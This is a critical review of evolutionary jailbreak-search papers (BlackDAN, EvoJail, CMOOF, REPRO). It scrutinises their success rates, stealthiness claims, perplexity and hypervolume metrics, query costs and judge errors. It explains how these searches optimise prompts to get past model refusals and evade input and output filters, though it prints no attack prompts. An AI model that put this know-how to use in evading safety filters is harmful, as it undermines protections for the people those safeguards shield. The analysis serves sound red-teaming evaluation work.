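NSGA-II produces a front of prompts, but calculating a success rate usually requires one response per request. Wang and colleagues write that they select the responses with the higher similarity scores. Taken literally, this rule is strange because, on a front with two goals, the most relevant response also has the lowest harmfulness score. In the example used to explain NSGA-II, the rule would pick D, the candidate that resembled a polite refusal.

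The success rates are too high for this to have happened often. Perhaps the final fronts contained few refusals, or the researchers applied the rule only to responses that already counted as harmful. They also define a success rate for the "highest-ranked" responses, but all members of the first front have the same rank, so the definition does not specify which response to count.

### Stealthiness without a score

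In the abstract and conclusion, Wang and colleagues name stealthiness as a third goal of the search, and the abstract listed for ICML 2025 still includes the claim. But the method has only the two fitness functions above, and neither measures whether a detector would notice the prompt. The experiments do not measure stealthiness either, since they include no perplexity scores and no test against a filter.

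The prompts may well be fluent, for the same reason that AutoDAN's were. Wang and colleagues also argue that keeping responses relevant makes the attacks harder to detect. That is hard to accept when a filter checks the model's responses, because the first fitness function rewards the harmfulness that such a filter is meant to detect. A service that ran Llama Guard 2 on its outputs would tend to block the responses that BlackDAN selects for.

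An earlier genetic search had already measured detectability. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Mirror Jailbreak*, also described their problem as one with several goals, though they treated success as a requirement and did no Pareto sorting. Among prompts that got past the model's refusals, the search looked for the one most similar to the original request. (This is similarity between prompt and request. BlackDAN compares the response with the request.)

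On Llama 2, Li and colleagues reported a success rate of 66.0%, compared with 30.6% for the one-level AutoDAN. A public classifier for prompt injections flagged all of AutoDAN's prompts and none of theirs. They counted an average of 2.5 out-of-place words per prompt, compared with 22.2 for AutoDAN and 1.6 for the plain requests.

The same classifier flagged none of the plain harmful requests either, so passing it shows only that a prompt doesn't look like an injection. A filter that looks for harmful subject matter might catch a prompt more easily the closer the prompt stays to the original request. Still, Li and colleagues named their detectors and gave the results, so readers can judge what kind of stealthiness they achieved, which isn't possible for BlackDAN's claim.

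Wang and colleagues call their framework "theoretically extensible" to any number of goals. The sorting procedure would accept a third function, such as a detector's score for the prompt, but the search's ability to still find good prompts would need testing. It might struggle, since GCG had trouble when Jain and colleagues added perplexity to its loss.

### Harmfulness alone

The first experiments leave out relevance as well, so they test a genetic search whose only goal is a high harmfulness score on AdvBench's 520 requests. Wang and colleagues evolved prompts on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, then tried them on three other models. One variant gave Llama Guard 2 only the response, and the other also gave it the request.

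| Target model | BlackDAN, request and response | BlackDAN, response only | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat (direct) | 93.1% | 80.4% | 60.7% | 45.3% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 (transfer) | 99.2% | 89.6% | 72.9% | 13.7% |
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 (transfer) | 86.6% | 84.0% | 69.2% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 8B (transfer) | 60.1% | 72.1% | 45.0% | 12.3% |

Giving the classifier the request as well as the response improved results by nearly 13 points on Llama 2 but worsened them by 12 on Llama 3. Wang and colleagues call the latter a slight decline and do not explain it. A classifier given the request can reward a harmful answer to that particular request, so this variant may already favour relevance to some degree. The formula for f₁ includes only the response, and it is unclear which variant the later two-goal searches used.

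The GCG and AutoDAN figures for Llama 2 and the smaller Vicuna are within about a tenth of a point of those AutoDAN's developers published a year earlier. The running times also match, at about 15 minutes per request for GCG and 12 for AutoDAN. Wang and colleagues seem to have copied these numbers rather than rerun the attacks. If so, BlackDAN's sixfold speed advantage over AutoDAN, at about two minutes per request, may partly reflect different hardware.

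The models may also differ. AutoDAN's developers described their Vicuna as a descendant of the first Llama, while Vicuna 1.5 descends from Llama 2. The copied figures also suggest that Wang and colleagues, like AutoDAN's developers, counted a response as a success if it contained no refusal phrases, although Wang and colleagues do not specify this for the table.

GCG's 45.3% is high compared with other tests on Llama 2. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark for jailbreak attacks, reports 3% for GCG with Llama 3 70B as the judge. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, got 2% with Llama Guard as the judge. The requests, settings and judges all differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to refusal phrases. But an attack's lead over GCG depends on which GCG result it is compared with.

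The table doesn't show how often each model answers the plain requests, which is a baseline the transfer results need. On a different set of 100 harmful questions, Li and colleagues found that without any attack, 32% of Vicuna 7B's responses contained no refusal phrase, compared with 1.4% for Llama 2. Transfer to Vicuna is therefore a fairly easy test. Vicuna 1.5 is also a fine-tuned Llama 2, so the transfer is within one model family.

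Wang and colleagues go further and describe all the models in the table as derived from Llama 2 7B chat. This cannot be right for Vicuna 13B, which is nearly twice as large, or for Llama 3, which Meta trained separately. The mistake understates their evidence of transfer, because success on Llama 3 is stronger evidence than success on a model derived from Llama 2 would be.

Wang and colleagues report that a search levels off at around generation 50, but they give neither the population size nor the number of queries. Fifty generations in two minutes would leave 2.4 seconds for each, including the time for the target to respond and the classifier to score the responses. Either the population was small, or many searches stopped well before generation 50.

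### Adding relevance

The next experiment compares one-goal and two-goal searches on open models. Wang and colleagues evolved prompts for harmfulness alone on each model, tested them on that model and on the others, and then ran the search with both goals on each model. They report that the success rate on the model the search had attacked was always at least as high with both goals as with harmfulness alone.

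Searching for a single goal often left little room for improvement. On AquilaChat-7B, the search for harmfulness alone succeeded on 519 of the 520 requests (99.8%). On Llama 2 7B, the best single-goal search succeeded 93.1% of the time and the two-goal search 95.4%, a difference of 12 requests. That difference could easily be chance, especially since a genetic search gives somewhat different results each time and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

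Prompts evolved on Llama 2 for harmfulness alone even transferred better to Vicuna 7B than those from the two-goal search, succeeding 99.2% of the time compared with 97.5%. Wang and colleagues also call the two-goal prompts more generalizable, but the results they cite come from attacks on the same model that the search had used, so they don't measure transfer.

One of the targets, GPT-2 XL, has no safeguards to bypass, because OpenAI released it in 2019 as a plain text predictor without safety training. It is unlikely to produce refusal phrases, so a test that looks for them counts almost any output as a success. Its jailbreak success rate is therefore meaningless, though Wang and colleagues list it among the more vulnerable models. The same applies to Minitron-8B-Base, another target, if it is the pretrained model its name suggests.

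More importantly, these comparisons do not measure what the second goal was supposed to change. The relevance goal was meant to remove harmful text about the wrong subject, but such text contains no refusal phrase, so it counts as a success with or without that goal. Wang and colleagues could have compared the similarity scores of the two kinds of search, or had people grade whether the responses answered the request, but they report neither. They report grades from their second judge, GPT-4, only for the search with two goals, so those grades don't allow a comparison either.

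BlackDAN reports a similar comparison on models that accept images, using MM-SafetyBench, a set of 5,040 text-image pairs in 13 categories. The targets were two versions of LLaVA, an open model that combines an image encoder with a language model. The two-goal search did better in every category and with every image type, and often reached 100% on the version built on Mistral.

This is the most consistent evidence for the second goal. But the method evolves only text, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how the images entered the search or which judge produced these rates. The categories include health consultations, where a model may answer a question without any safeguard failing. If the judge again looked for refusal phrases, it could have counted some ordinary answers as successes.

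### The comparison with other attacks

Wang and colleagues then compared the two-goal search with three published attacks. PAIR uses a language model to write a prompt and refine it after each failure. TAP is a branching version of PAIR, and DeepInception uses a ready-made prompt design. Each attack has two success rates. The first counts responses without a refusal phrase, and the second counts responses that GPT-4 graded 5 or higher on a scale from 1 to 10.

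| Attack | Llama 2 7B: phrases / GPT-4 judge | Vicuna 7B: phrases / GPT-4 judge | GPT-3.5: phrases / GPT-4 judge | GPT-4: phrases / GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 5.2% / 4.0% | 62.1% / 41.9% | 51.3% / 34.0% | 48.1% / 30.0% |
| TAP | 30.2% / 23.5% | 31.5% / 25.6% | 48.1% / 5.4% | 36.0% / 11.9% |
| DeepInception | 77.5% / 31.2% | 92.7% / 41.5% | 68.5% / 40.0% | 61.9% / 22.7% |
| BlackDAN | 95.4% / 93.8% | 97.5% / 96.0% | 75.9% / 44.8% | 71.4% / 28.0% |

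In Wang and colleagues' table, PAIR scores 30.0% and BlackDAN 28.0% when GPT-4 is both target and judge. This contradicts their conclusion that BlackDAN has the highest score on both measures for every model. The difference is too small to show that PAIR is better, but BlackDAN no longer has the 23-point lead it has when success is measured by refusal phrases.

The GPT-4 judge deserves more weight here than the list of refusal phrases. In a test by AutoDAN's developers, GPT-4 matched the majority view of five people on 45 of 50 responses, while a list of refusal phrases matched it on only 38. BlackDAN's version of the GPT-4 judge is fairly lenient, since a grade of 5 is enough, whereas Chao and colleagues, who developed PAIR, counted only a grade of 10. A stricter threshold could lower BlackDAN's 28.0% but not raise it.

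The two measures nearly agree for BlackDAN on Llama 2, at 95.4% and 93.8%, but are 43 points apart on GPT-4. Llama 2 does give answers that are neither refusals nor fully harmful, since DeepInception's rate on the same model falls from 77.5% to 31.2% when the judge changes. So BlackDAN does seem to have an advantage on the open models. Its search ranks responses by how harmful a classifier rates them, and it makes sense that a second model would rate most of the responses it keeps as harmful too.

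It is unclear which version of Llama 2 was tested. Wang and colleagues list Llama-2-7b-hf, usually the name of the version without chat or safety training, but the earlier table names the chat version. PAIR's 5.2% success rate, measured by refusal phrases, suggests the chat version, since a model without safety training would seldom refuse. This inference holds only if all four attacks were tested on the same model.

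Wang and colleagues are less clear about how they tested the closed models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They do not include either in their list of tested models or say which versions they used. They also do not explain whether they ran the search against these models directly or reused prompts evolved on an open one. Either is possible, because BlackDAN needs only the text of a model's responses.

The gap between the two measures on GPT-4 may mean that the prompts were reused rather than found by searching on GPT-4 directly. A direct search should favour responses that Llama Guard 2 classifies as harmful. For every 100 responses without a refusal phrase, the GPT-4 judge accepted about 98 from Llama 2 and 39 from GPT-4. However, a direct search that mostly failed to find harmful responses would produce the same gap.

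The difference affects how many queries the search needs. Chao and colleagues limited PAIR to 90 queries per request, and a direct search over 50 generations would exceed that limit with only two new prompts per generation.

BlackDAN's tests on closed models probably used a different number of requests from the rival attacks in the same table, or counted several responses per request. Its figures of 71.4% and 28.0% on GPT-4 and 75.9% on GPT-3.5 cannot come from one response to each of AdvBench's 520 requests, if Wang and colleagues rounded in the usual way. For example, 371 successes would be 71.3% and 372 would be 71.5%. All the other figures in the table fit 520 requests, including all 24 for the rival attacks, although only about half of such percentages would fit by chance.

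The table also favors BlackDAN by leaving out an attack that combines a hand-written prompt with random search. *JailbreakBench* reports success rates for that attack of 90% on Llama 2 and 78% on GPT-4. The attack needs more access than BlackDAN because it uses the target's output probabilities, and it was tested with different requests and a different judge. But its result on GPT-4, from a judge that reads the whole response, is far above 28.0%. A search with several goals may therefore not be the best way to get harmful answers from these models.

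### The rank boundary hypothesis

Wang and colleagues also wanted to use Pareto ranks to explain why models reject some prompts and accept others. They proposed that each rank has its own region in embedding space, with distinct boundaries between the regions, and called this the rank boundary hypothesis. They argue that if it were true, the ranks would help to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones and to find a concrete safety boundary.

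To test it, they embedded samples from the best and worst ranks, using a different embedding model from the one in the fitness function so that they would not be plotting the same numbers the search had optimised. They then reduced the embeddings to two or three dimensions. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups, separated the best ranks from the worst. They also plotted all the ranks on a sphere and marked the average position of each. The averages moved smoothly from the worst rank to the best.

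These two findings are in tension. If positions change smoothly from rank to rank, there may be no boundary at all. Comparing only the extremes can make one seem to exist, just as a group of very short people and a group of very tall people are clearly separated even though height varies continuously. Comparing neighbouring ranks, such as the first and second, would be more informative.

Even a real boundary between ranks would not separate safe responses from unsafe ones, because a rank depends on which other candidates are in the population. The best rank consists of refusals if the search fails completely, and even the worst may be harmful if it succeeds completely. Ranks also mix the two goals. In the earlier example, the on-topic refusal D was in the first front and the moderately harmful E was in the second, so a line between those fronts would put the safer response on the supposedly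 unsafe side.

The separation may also have simpler causes. Prompts in the best ranks are often related, because good parents leave more offspring, and related prompts share sentences. They would lie close together in embedding space even if the shared text had no effect on the target model. If the plotted samples were responses (the descriptions of the plots mention prompts, but the introduction proposes to study responses), refusals would cluster because they use the same few phrases. Changing the embedding model removes neither cause. It also doesn't fully remove the influence of the relevance score, since two good embedding models will mostly place the same texts close together by topic.

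A useful safety boundary marks where a particular target model changes from refusing to complying. To find it, researchers could fit a boundary on prompts for some requests, then check whether it predicts refusals for new requests, using prompts from an unrelated search. They could also edit prompts to cross the boundary and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues did neither, so their plots show that the best and worst candidates differ, but not that the target model responds to this difference.

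## EvoJail: attack success against fluency of the output

In *Evolving Jailbreaks*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented EvoJail, a search that scores the fluency of the target model's response, which BlackDAN did not score. EvoJail evolves ways of disguising a harmful request, using a language model to propose the variations. Hong and colleagues mostly treat fluency as a measure of quality, but they also read it as a sign of stealthiness, the goal that BlackDAN's developers named but did not measure.

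EvoJail maximises each candidate's attack success rate and minimises the perplexity of the responses. It sorts candidates into fronts by Pareto dominance, as NSGA-II does, but favours success. Half the time it draws parents from the candidates with the highest success rates, and otherwise it uses a tournament based on dominance. At the end it ranks the first front by success, which is sensible because a fluent refusal could also be on that front.

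### What perplexity measures

For a response r made up of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, the perplexity is

PPL(r) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

where P is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose a model reads "The soup is hot", with each word as one token, and gives the four words probabilities of 0.1, 0.04, 0.5 and 0.05. Their product is 0.0001, and the fourth root of that is 0.1. The perplexity is the inverse, 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words.

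If the sentence ended in "Tuesday" instead, and the model gave that word a probability of 0.000005, the perplexity would be 100. But the formula averages over the whole text, so one odd word matters much less in a long response. In a response of 100 tokens, the same swap would raise the perplexity only from 10 to about 11.

Hong and colleagues calculated perplexity using probabilities from GPT2-XL, which was also one of BlackDAN's targets. They write that low perplexity shows that the target model can fluently process and complete the disguised prompt. But their formula measures only how predictable the response is to GPT2-XL, and includes neither the prompt nor the target's own probabilities.

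Perplexity is an unreliable measure even of quality. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, ran a smaller GPT-2 on sentences from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. When they repeated the last ten tokens of each text twelve times, the average perplexity fell from 412 to under 5, although the text was much worse. Removing the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280. Short texts also tended to have higher perplexity than long ones. Two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77 and 188 separately, but 61 when joined. The effect of length mostly disappears above about 100 tokens, so it may matter little for long responses. However, a target model that repeats itself over and over would still receive an excellent score.

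### Whether fluent output is stealthy

An input filter checks the prompt before the target model responds, so the fluency of the response cannot affect the filter's decision. Perplexity filters, such as the one that *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) evaluates, measure the perplexity of the prompt. EvoJail's prompts might well have high perplexity, since Hong and colleagues describe attacks of this type as using inputs that are far from the model's training data and that people often cannot understand. They report neither the perplexity of their prompts nor a test against any filter.

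An attack can look stealthy when judged by the perplexity of its prompts but not when judged by the perplexity of the responses. *OpenRT* (2026), a framework for testing models, measured the prompts of many published attacks. It placed the hand-designed CodeAttack in its stealthiest group, with a perplexity of 5.4, while FlipAttack scored 412. Hong and colleagues measured the responses instead and found that, on Llama-3.1-8B, CodeAttack's had much higher perplexity than EvoJail's. They consider CodeAttack the less stealthy of the two, but a perplexity filter on inputs would probably let its prompts through.

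Fluency doesn't hide harmful content from an output filter. The defence in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) has the target model reread its own response outside the conversation and judge whether it is harmful. A clearly written response should, if anything, be easier to judge. Low perplexity would help against a filter that blocked garbled text, but most safety filters aren't designed to do that.

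Two detectors can also produce very different results for the same attack. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran another hand-designed attack, CodeChameleon, on Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 5% of the prompts and 24% of the responses. PromptGuard, a Meta classifier that detects jailbreaks and injections, flagged 100% of the prompts and 5% of the responses. The response rates include refusals, which a filter has no reason to flag. A single perplexity score for the responses could not summarise these four rates.

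Fluency seems to be more closely related to success. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) found with a different attack that responses with high perplexity almost always got low harmfulness scores, since incoherent text rarely contains usable help. Hong and colleagues also call the second goal "output quality", which therefore fits better than "stealthiness". But measuring fluency does less than BlackDAN's relevance score was meant to do, because a fluent response about the wrong subject also has low perplexity. In EvoJail, only the judge can reject such a response.

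### The experiment

Hong and colleagues tested EvoJail on 18 instances, each pairing one of six groups of ten harmful requests with one of three target models. Three groups came from the question set of GPTFuzzer, an earlier jailbreak search, and three from JailbreakBench's set of 100 harmful behaviours. The targets were the chat version of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1 nano, a small closed model from OpenAI. Each search used a population of 10 and ran for 20 iterations, scoring about 200 new candidates.

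The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 proposed the variations and also judged whether the attacks had succeeded. This double role is only a limited conflict, because the target model wrote the responses being judged. The bigger risk, as with ForgeDAN, is that the same judge guides the search and supplies the reported results. Hong and colleagues also say that in two successful examples EvoJail avoids producing explicitly harmful content while covering the key elements of the attack, which leaves some doubt about how much help the responses gave.

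Hong and colleagues compared EvoJail with six published attacks, mostly hand-designed, using their default settings: CipherChat, Jailbroken, FlipAttack, CodeAttack, CodeChameleon and ReNeLLM. They scored each method by hypervolume, the area of goal space that its solutions dominate. Each cell below gives EvoJail's hypervolume, then that of the best baseline for that instance.

| Target model | GPTFuzzer 1 | GPTFuzzer 2 | GPTFuzzer 3 | JailbreakBench 1 | JailbreakBench 2 | JailbreakBench 3 |
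|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.524 / 0.309 | 0.670 / 0.355 | 0.665 / 0.447 | 0.450 / 0.248 | 0.419 / 0.241 | 0.456 / 0.248 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.708 / 0.620 | 0.770 / 0.595 | 0.696 / 0.588 | 0.591 / 0.546 | 0.691 / 0.589 | 0.707 / 0.578 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.616 / 0.676 | 0.755 / 0.713 | 0.610 / 0.687 | 0.548 / 0.551 | 0.589 / 0.553 | 0.659 / 0.636 |

EvoJail has the highest hypervolume in 15 of the 18 instances, and leads by a wide margin on Llama-2. Its three losses are all on GPT-4.1 nano, where CodeAttack is the best baseline every time. CodeAttack's average over the six instances on that model is slightly higher than EvoJail's, at 0.636 to 0.630. But CodeAttack barely works on Llama-2, with hypervolumes of about 0.05, so EvoJail's advantage is that it can adapt to the target.

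EvoJail searched on the same ten requests that the table reports, while the baselines had fixed designs. With so few requests, some of its lead could be luck. If each of 200 candidates had a 50% chance of success on every request, about 11 would succeed on at least eight of the ten, and a search would keep those.

The comparison also doesn't show what the second goal, minimising the perplexity of responses, added, because no baseline ran the same search with success as its only goal. The hypervolume depends partly on this perplexity, which the baselines were not designed to minimise.

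### What the hypervolume hides

For a single solution, the hypervolume here is the success rate multiplied by one minus the normalised perplexity. A value of 0.6 could mean that an attack works 60% of the time with the most fluent responses in the experiment, or that it always works but the responses are less fluent, with a normalised perplexity of 0.4. The paper's tables give only hypervolumes, so a tester who wants to know which is true has to look at the plots, which show the two goals separately.

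The result also depends on normalisation. Hong and colleagues rescaled success and perplexity by the ranges observed in their experiments, but do not report those ranges. They used [0, 1] as the reference point, presumably meaning no success and the worst perplexity. As Guerreiro and colleagues point out, rescaling a goal does not change which of two sets has the larger hypervolume. This holds only if the reference point stays at the same place on the original scale, and here it moves with the worst perplexity observed.

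Suppose one attack succeeds 60% of the time with a perplexity of 10, and another succeeds 70% of the time with a perplexity of 40. If the perplexity scale runs from 0 to 50, their hypervolumes are 0.48 and 0.14, so the first attack ranks higher. If the scale runs from 0 to 1,000, perhaps because some other method produced gibberish, the hypervolumes are about 0.59 and 0.67, and the second attack ranks higher. The ranking changes because the wider scale makes both perplexities look close to perfect, so success decides it.

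*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) has a similar example with whole sets of solutions. One set contains two extreme solutions, and the other contains four balanced ones. The balanced set wins 19 to 11 with a nearby reference point but loses 94 to 96 with a more distant one. Choosing the reference point without using the results of the methods under comparison can make comparisons steadier. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) does this by drawing random solutions and placing the reference point slightly beyond the worst scores on their front, so adding a bad competitor doesn't change the ranking of the others.

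Adding a solution to a set can also raise its hypervolume but never lower it, so a method that contributes more solutions has an advantage. EvoJail returns a selection from an archive of every generation, whereas a hand-designed attack is limited to the variants its designers wrote. *Effects of Archive Size on Computation Time and Solution Quality* (2022) found, on standard test problems, that choosing the final set from a larger archive often increased its hypervolume. Hong and colleagues do not state how many solutions each baseline contributed. Some of EvoJail's lead may therefore come from contributing more solutions, though this is unlikely to explain all of the gap on Llama-2.

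### Requests the search had not seen

Hong and colleagues next pooled strategies from several searches, up to 16 in all, and tested them on the held-out requests. For each request, they kept the response with the highest success score and broke ties by lowest perplexity. They applied the same rule to the baselines.

| Target model and requests | EvoJail | CodeAttack | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
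| Llama-2-7B, GPTFuzzer | 0.762 | 0.059 | 0.340 |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 0.709 | 0.058 | 0.315 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTFuzzer | 0.790 | 0.739 | 0.657 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 0.756 | 0.715 | 0.584 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPTFuzzer | 0.676 | 0.688 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, JailbreakBench | 0.549 | 0.610 | 0.419 |

EvoJail's strategies carry over to new requests, which partly addresses the concern that their success was due to luck. But CodeAttack, which uses no search, beats EvoJail on both sets for the closed model.

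Hong and colleagues acknowledge that CodeAttack had a slightly higher success rate than EvoJail on Llama-3.1, and that EvoJail got the larger hypervolume because its responses had much lower perplexity. By success rate alone, CodeAttack would rank first. For GPT-4.1 nano on the JailbreakBench requests, EvoJail may rank first by that measure, since Hong and colleagues call its success rate more competitive despite its smaller hypervolume.

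Keeping the best of several responses also favours whichever method has more strategies. If each strategy had an independent 20% chance of working on a request, a pool of four would succeed on 59% of requests and a pool of 16 on 97%. Real strategies tend to fail on the same requests, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still be large. On Llama-2, EvoJail needed at least 14 strategies before it dominated Jailbroken. On Llama-3.1 with JailbreakBench's requests, four were enough to dominate CodeChameleon.

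Hong and colleagues found that success rose as the pool grew from 3 to 16 strategies, and they take this as evidence that the strategies are diverse. But adding responses to choose from cannot make the best one worse, and even 16 copies of one strategy would do better than a single copy if the target's responses varied between tries. A better test of diversity would compare the pool with the same number of repeated tries of its best strategy.

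The dominance results are the firmest, because neither normalisation nor the reference point can reverse them. With its full pool, EvoJail dominated every baseline on Llama-2. On GPT-4.1 nano with GPTFuzzer's requests, CodeAttack still dominated EvoJail after Hong and colleagues enlarged the pool.

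## REPRO and CMOOF: query cost and the meaning of a 100% success rate

EvoJail's results showed that extra tries can raise a success rate without any single try getting better. Each try is also a query to the target model, which on a commercial service costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. CMOOF, a search method from 2026, makes query efficiency a goal of the search. REPRO, another search method from 2026, reports a 100% success rate at a median of 24 queries per request, and both figures depend heavily on its rule for when to stop.

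### What a query costs

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, argue for comparing black-box attacks at the same number of queries to the target. Commercial providers set quotas and rate limits, and repeated harmful requests may lead them to restrict or suspend an account. Queries are also easy to count, whereas outsiders usually don't know how much computation a closed model uses for each answer.

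Eleven published attacks were rerun with up to 100 queries per request. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five queries, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which keeps sampling random variants of a request. Within 100 queries, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. Which attack is better therefore depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

An average query count can also be misleading if it excludes failures. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of all requests after five queries each, and stops after 100 on the rest. The successful searches average five queries, but the attacker uses 105 queries per success. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) includes failed attempts in its measure of efficiency for this reason, and He and colleagues count the full query budget for every failure.

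Some attacks send the target fewer queries by doing more work where the provider can't see it. Across five target models, ReNeLLM succeeded on 98.7% of requests with an average of 3.9 queries, but it may call the attacker's language model many times before it sends anything to the target. Every attack that used a language model this way made many calls to that model, to the target, or to both.

### CMOOF: query efficiency as a goal

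In *Scaling the Strategy Wall*, Tao, Huang and Zheng (2026) present the Componentized Multi-Objective Optimization Framework (CMOOF), which uses NSGA-II to optimize attack templates for both attack success rate and query efficiency. CMOOF assembles the templates from components and aims to find ones that work for many requests.

An attack that uses a reusable template needs queries once to find the template, then more for each request. Suppose the search takes 10,000 queries and each request then takes two, while another attack searches afresh each time and needs 24. The template requires fewer queries in total after about 455 requests, so it could suit a tester with a large benchmark but not an attacker with one question.

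Success and query efficiency usually conflict, so a Pareto front is useful. It shows how much each extra query raises the success rate, and a tester with a strict quota can choose accordingly. As on other fronts, one end may be useless, in this case a template that uses only one query and almost never works.

Tao and colleagues report a highest success rate of 98.75%, on models such as Llama 3, and better query efficiency than the baselines. These two results may not describe the same template, because the template with the highest success rate on a Pareto front normally uses the most queries. A rate of 98.75% would also match 79 successes in 80 requests, in which case one more failure would lower it to 97.5%.

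### REPRO's four goals

Alotaibi and Ahmed described REPRO, short for Reflective Evolutionary Prompt Optimizer, in October 2026. The four goals in *REPRO* are success, transfer, low detectability and short prompts. Success and transfer both depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A jailbreak prompt succeeds on a request if it works under at least one of several system prompts, and its transfer score is the share of them under which it works. A jailbreak prompt that works under one of three system prompts scores 1 for success and 1/3 for transfer.

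Detectability is the number of words in the prompt that appear on a fixed list of suspicious terms, so it measures stealthiness only against filters that look for similar words.

The experiments tested only success. They used a single system prompt, so transfer was equal to success. Alotaibi and Ahmed state that they report no Pareto front, hypervolume, detectability or length, and they describe the multi-objective search as a working mechanism that they have not yet evaluated.

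REPRO's stopping rule would have limited the effect of the other goals anyway. When the search works on one request, a prompt either succeeds or fails, and the first success ends the run, so the search never tries to make a successful prompt shorter or less detectable. A small bonus for near misses helps the search reach a success, but the run still ends there.

### Where the median of 24 comes from

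REPRO starts with a population of 24 prompts. A small open model, usually a compressed Mistral-7B on one consumer graphics card, writes and combines them. Each later generation keeps the best three prompts and their scores, and tests 21 new ones. A run therefore uses 24 queries plus 21 for every generation after the first.

REPRO reached a 100% success rate on 50 AdvBench requests with all 36 target models, which range from Llama 2 to GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1. It also reached 100% with four models on JailbreakBench's 100 requests and with 11 models on 200 HarmBench requests. The query counts come from a much smaller set of runs for which Alotaibi and Ahmed kept logs.

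| Target model and requests | Runs | Mean queries | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench | 90 | 61.6 | 24 | 861 |
| GPT-4o mini, AdvBench | 27 | 231.1 | 24 | 5,589 |
| Grok 3 mini, AdvBench | 20 | 24.0 | 24 | 24 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, AdvBench | 24 | 49.4 | 24 | 465 |
| GPT-4o mini, JailbreakBench | 50 | 410.8 | 66 | 2,103 |
| All runs | 211 | 161.1 | 24 | 5,589 |

The evaluation is described as covering 211 behaviours (requests) on five target models, but GPT-4o mini appears twice, so there are only four models. The 90 runs on Gemma used a set of 50 requests, so at least 40 runs must have repeated a request.

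The median of 24 queries is the size of the starting population, which is the fewest a run can use even if the first prompt works. More than half of the runs ended before REPRO had evolved any prompts, including all 20 on Grok 3 mini. Harder requests raise the mean instead. For GPT-4o mini on AdvBench, one run used 5,589 queries, about 90% of the total, and the other 26 averaged 25.

Up to eight of the 24 prompts in the starting population could be ones that had already worked on other requests in earlier runs, and REPRO's library of ways to change a prompt grew from one target model to the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore warn against treating the 36 results as independent trials. They conclude only that a starting population that draws on earlier runs is usually enough. The JailbreakBench runs in the table appear to come from a later experiment without stored prompts, and their median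 was 66 queries, or three generations. The requests also differed, so the stored prompts may not explain the whole difference.

The paper compares REPRO with a random-search attack that uses up to 10,000 queries per request, and calls REPRO about 417 times more efficient. That figure compares REPRO's median query count with the other attack's maximum. The paper also reports the ratio between the two maximums, 5,589 for REPRO and 10,000 for the other attack, which is a factor of 1.8.

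### Stopping at the first acceptance

REPRO's judge is Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It scores candidates during the search, ends the run when it first accepts a response, and determines the reported success rate. If it wrongly accepts a response, REPRO records the request as solved and never returns to it. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that judge errors therefore accumulate in the reported rate. A 100% success rate means that, for every request, the search eventually found a response that Qwen3-8B accepted.

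Nguyen and colleagues give the arithmetic for judge errors over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly accepts a fraction f of failed responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K tries is

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

Suppose a target model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of its responses. The 24 tries in the starting population then have about a 38% chance of producing at least one false success, so 100 requests would yield about 38 reported successes. A second generation brings the total to 45 tries and the chance to 60%. After ten generations, or 213 tries, it is almost 99%. If the search runs for long enough, the reported success rate will reach 100%.

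The false successes occur on the requests for which the safeguards worked. Suppose the target gives harmful answers to 60 of 100 requests in the first generation and would never do so for the other 40. About 15 of those 40 become false successes, so the reported success rate is 75%. One in five reported successes is false, although the judge is wrong about only one in 50 failed responses.

Nguyen and colleagues saw this in practice without using an attack. None of their 50 plainly worded harmful requests succeeded against Llama 2 when they tried each once. When they tried each 100 times, a list of refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes. A language model with a stricter definition counted 25, and one of the researchers, reading informally, put the share at about 42%. So repeated tries expose real weaknesses as well as judge errors. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unmodified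 requests as many tries as the attack gets, a baseline that REPRO lacks.

The 2% example assumes independent errors, but real errors probably cluster. If the judge always wrongly reported success on 2% of requests and never on the rest, the false success rate would stay at 2% regardless of the number of tries. REPRO's results suggest some clustering. Some weakened versions of the system left five or six of 50 requests unsolved after up to 100 generations. With independent errors at 2%, only about one request in 25,000 would remain unsolved after just 500 queries. The judge's error rate must therefore have been well below 2% on the unsolved requests, though this reveals little about the solved ones.

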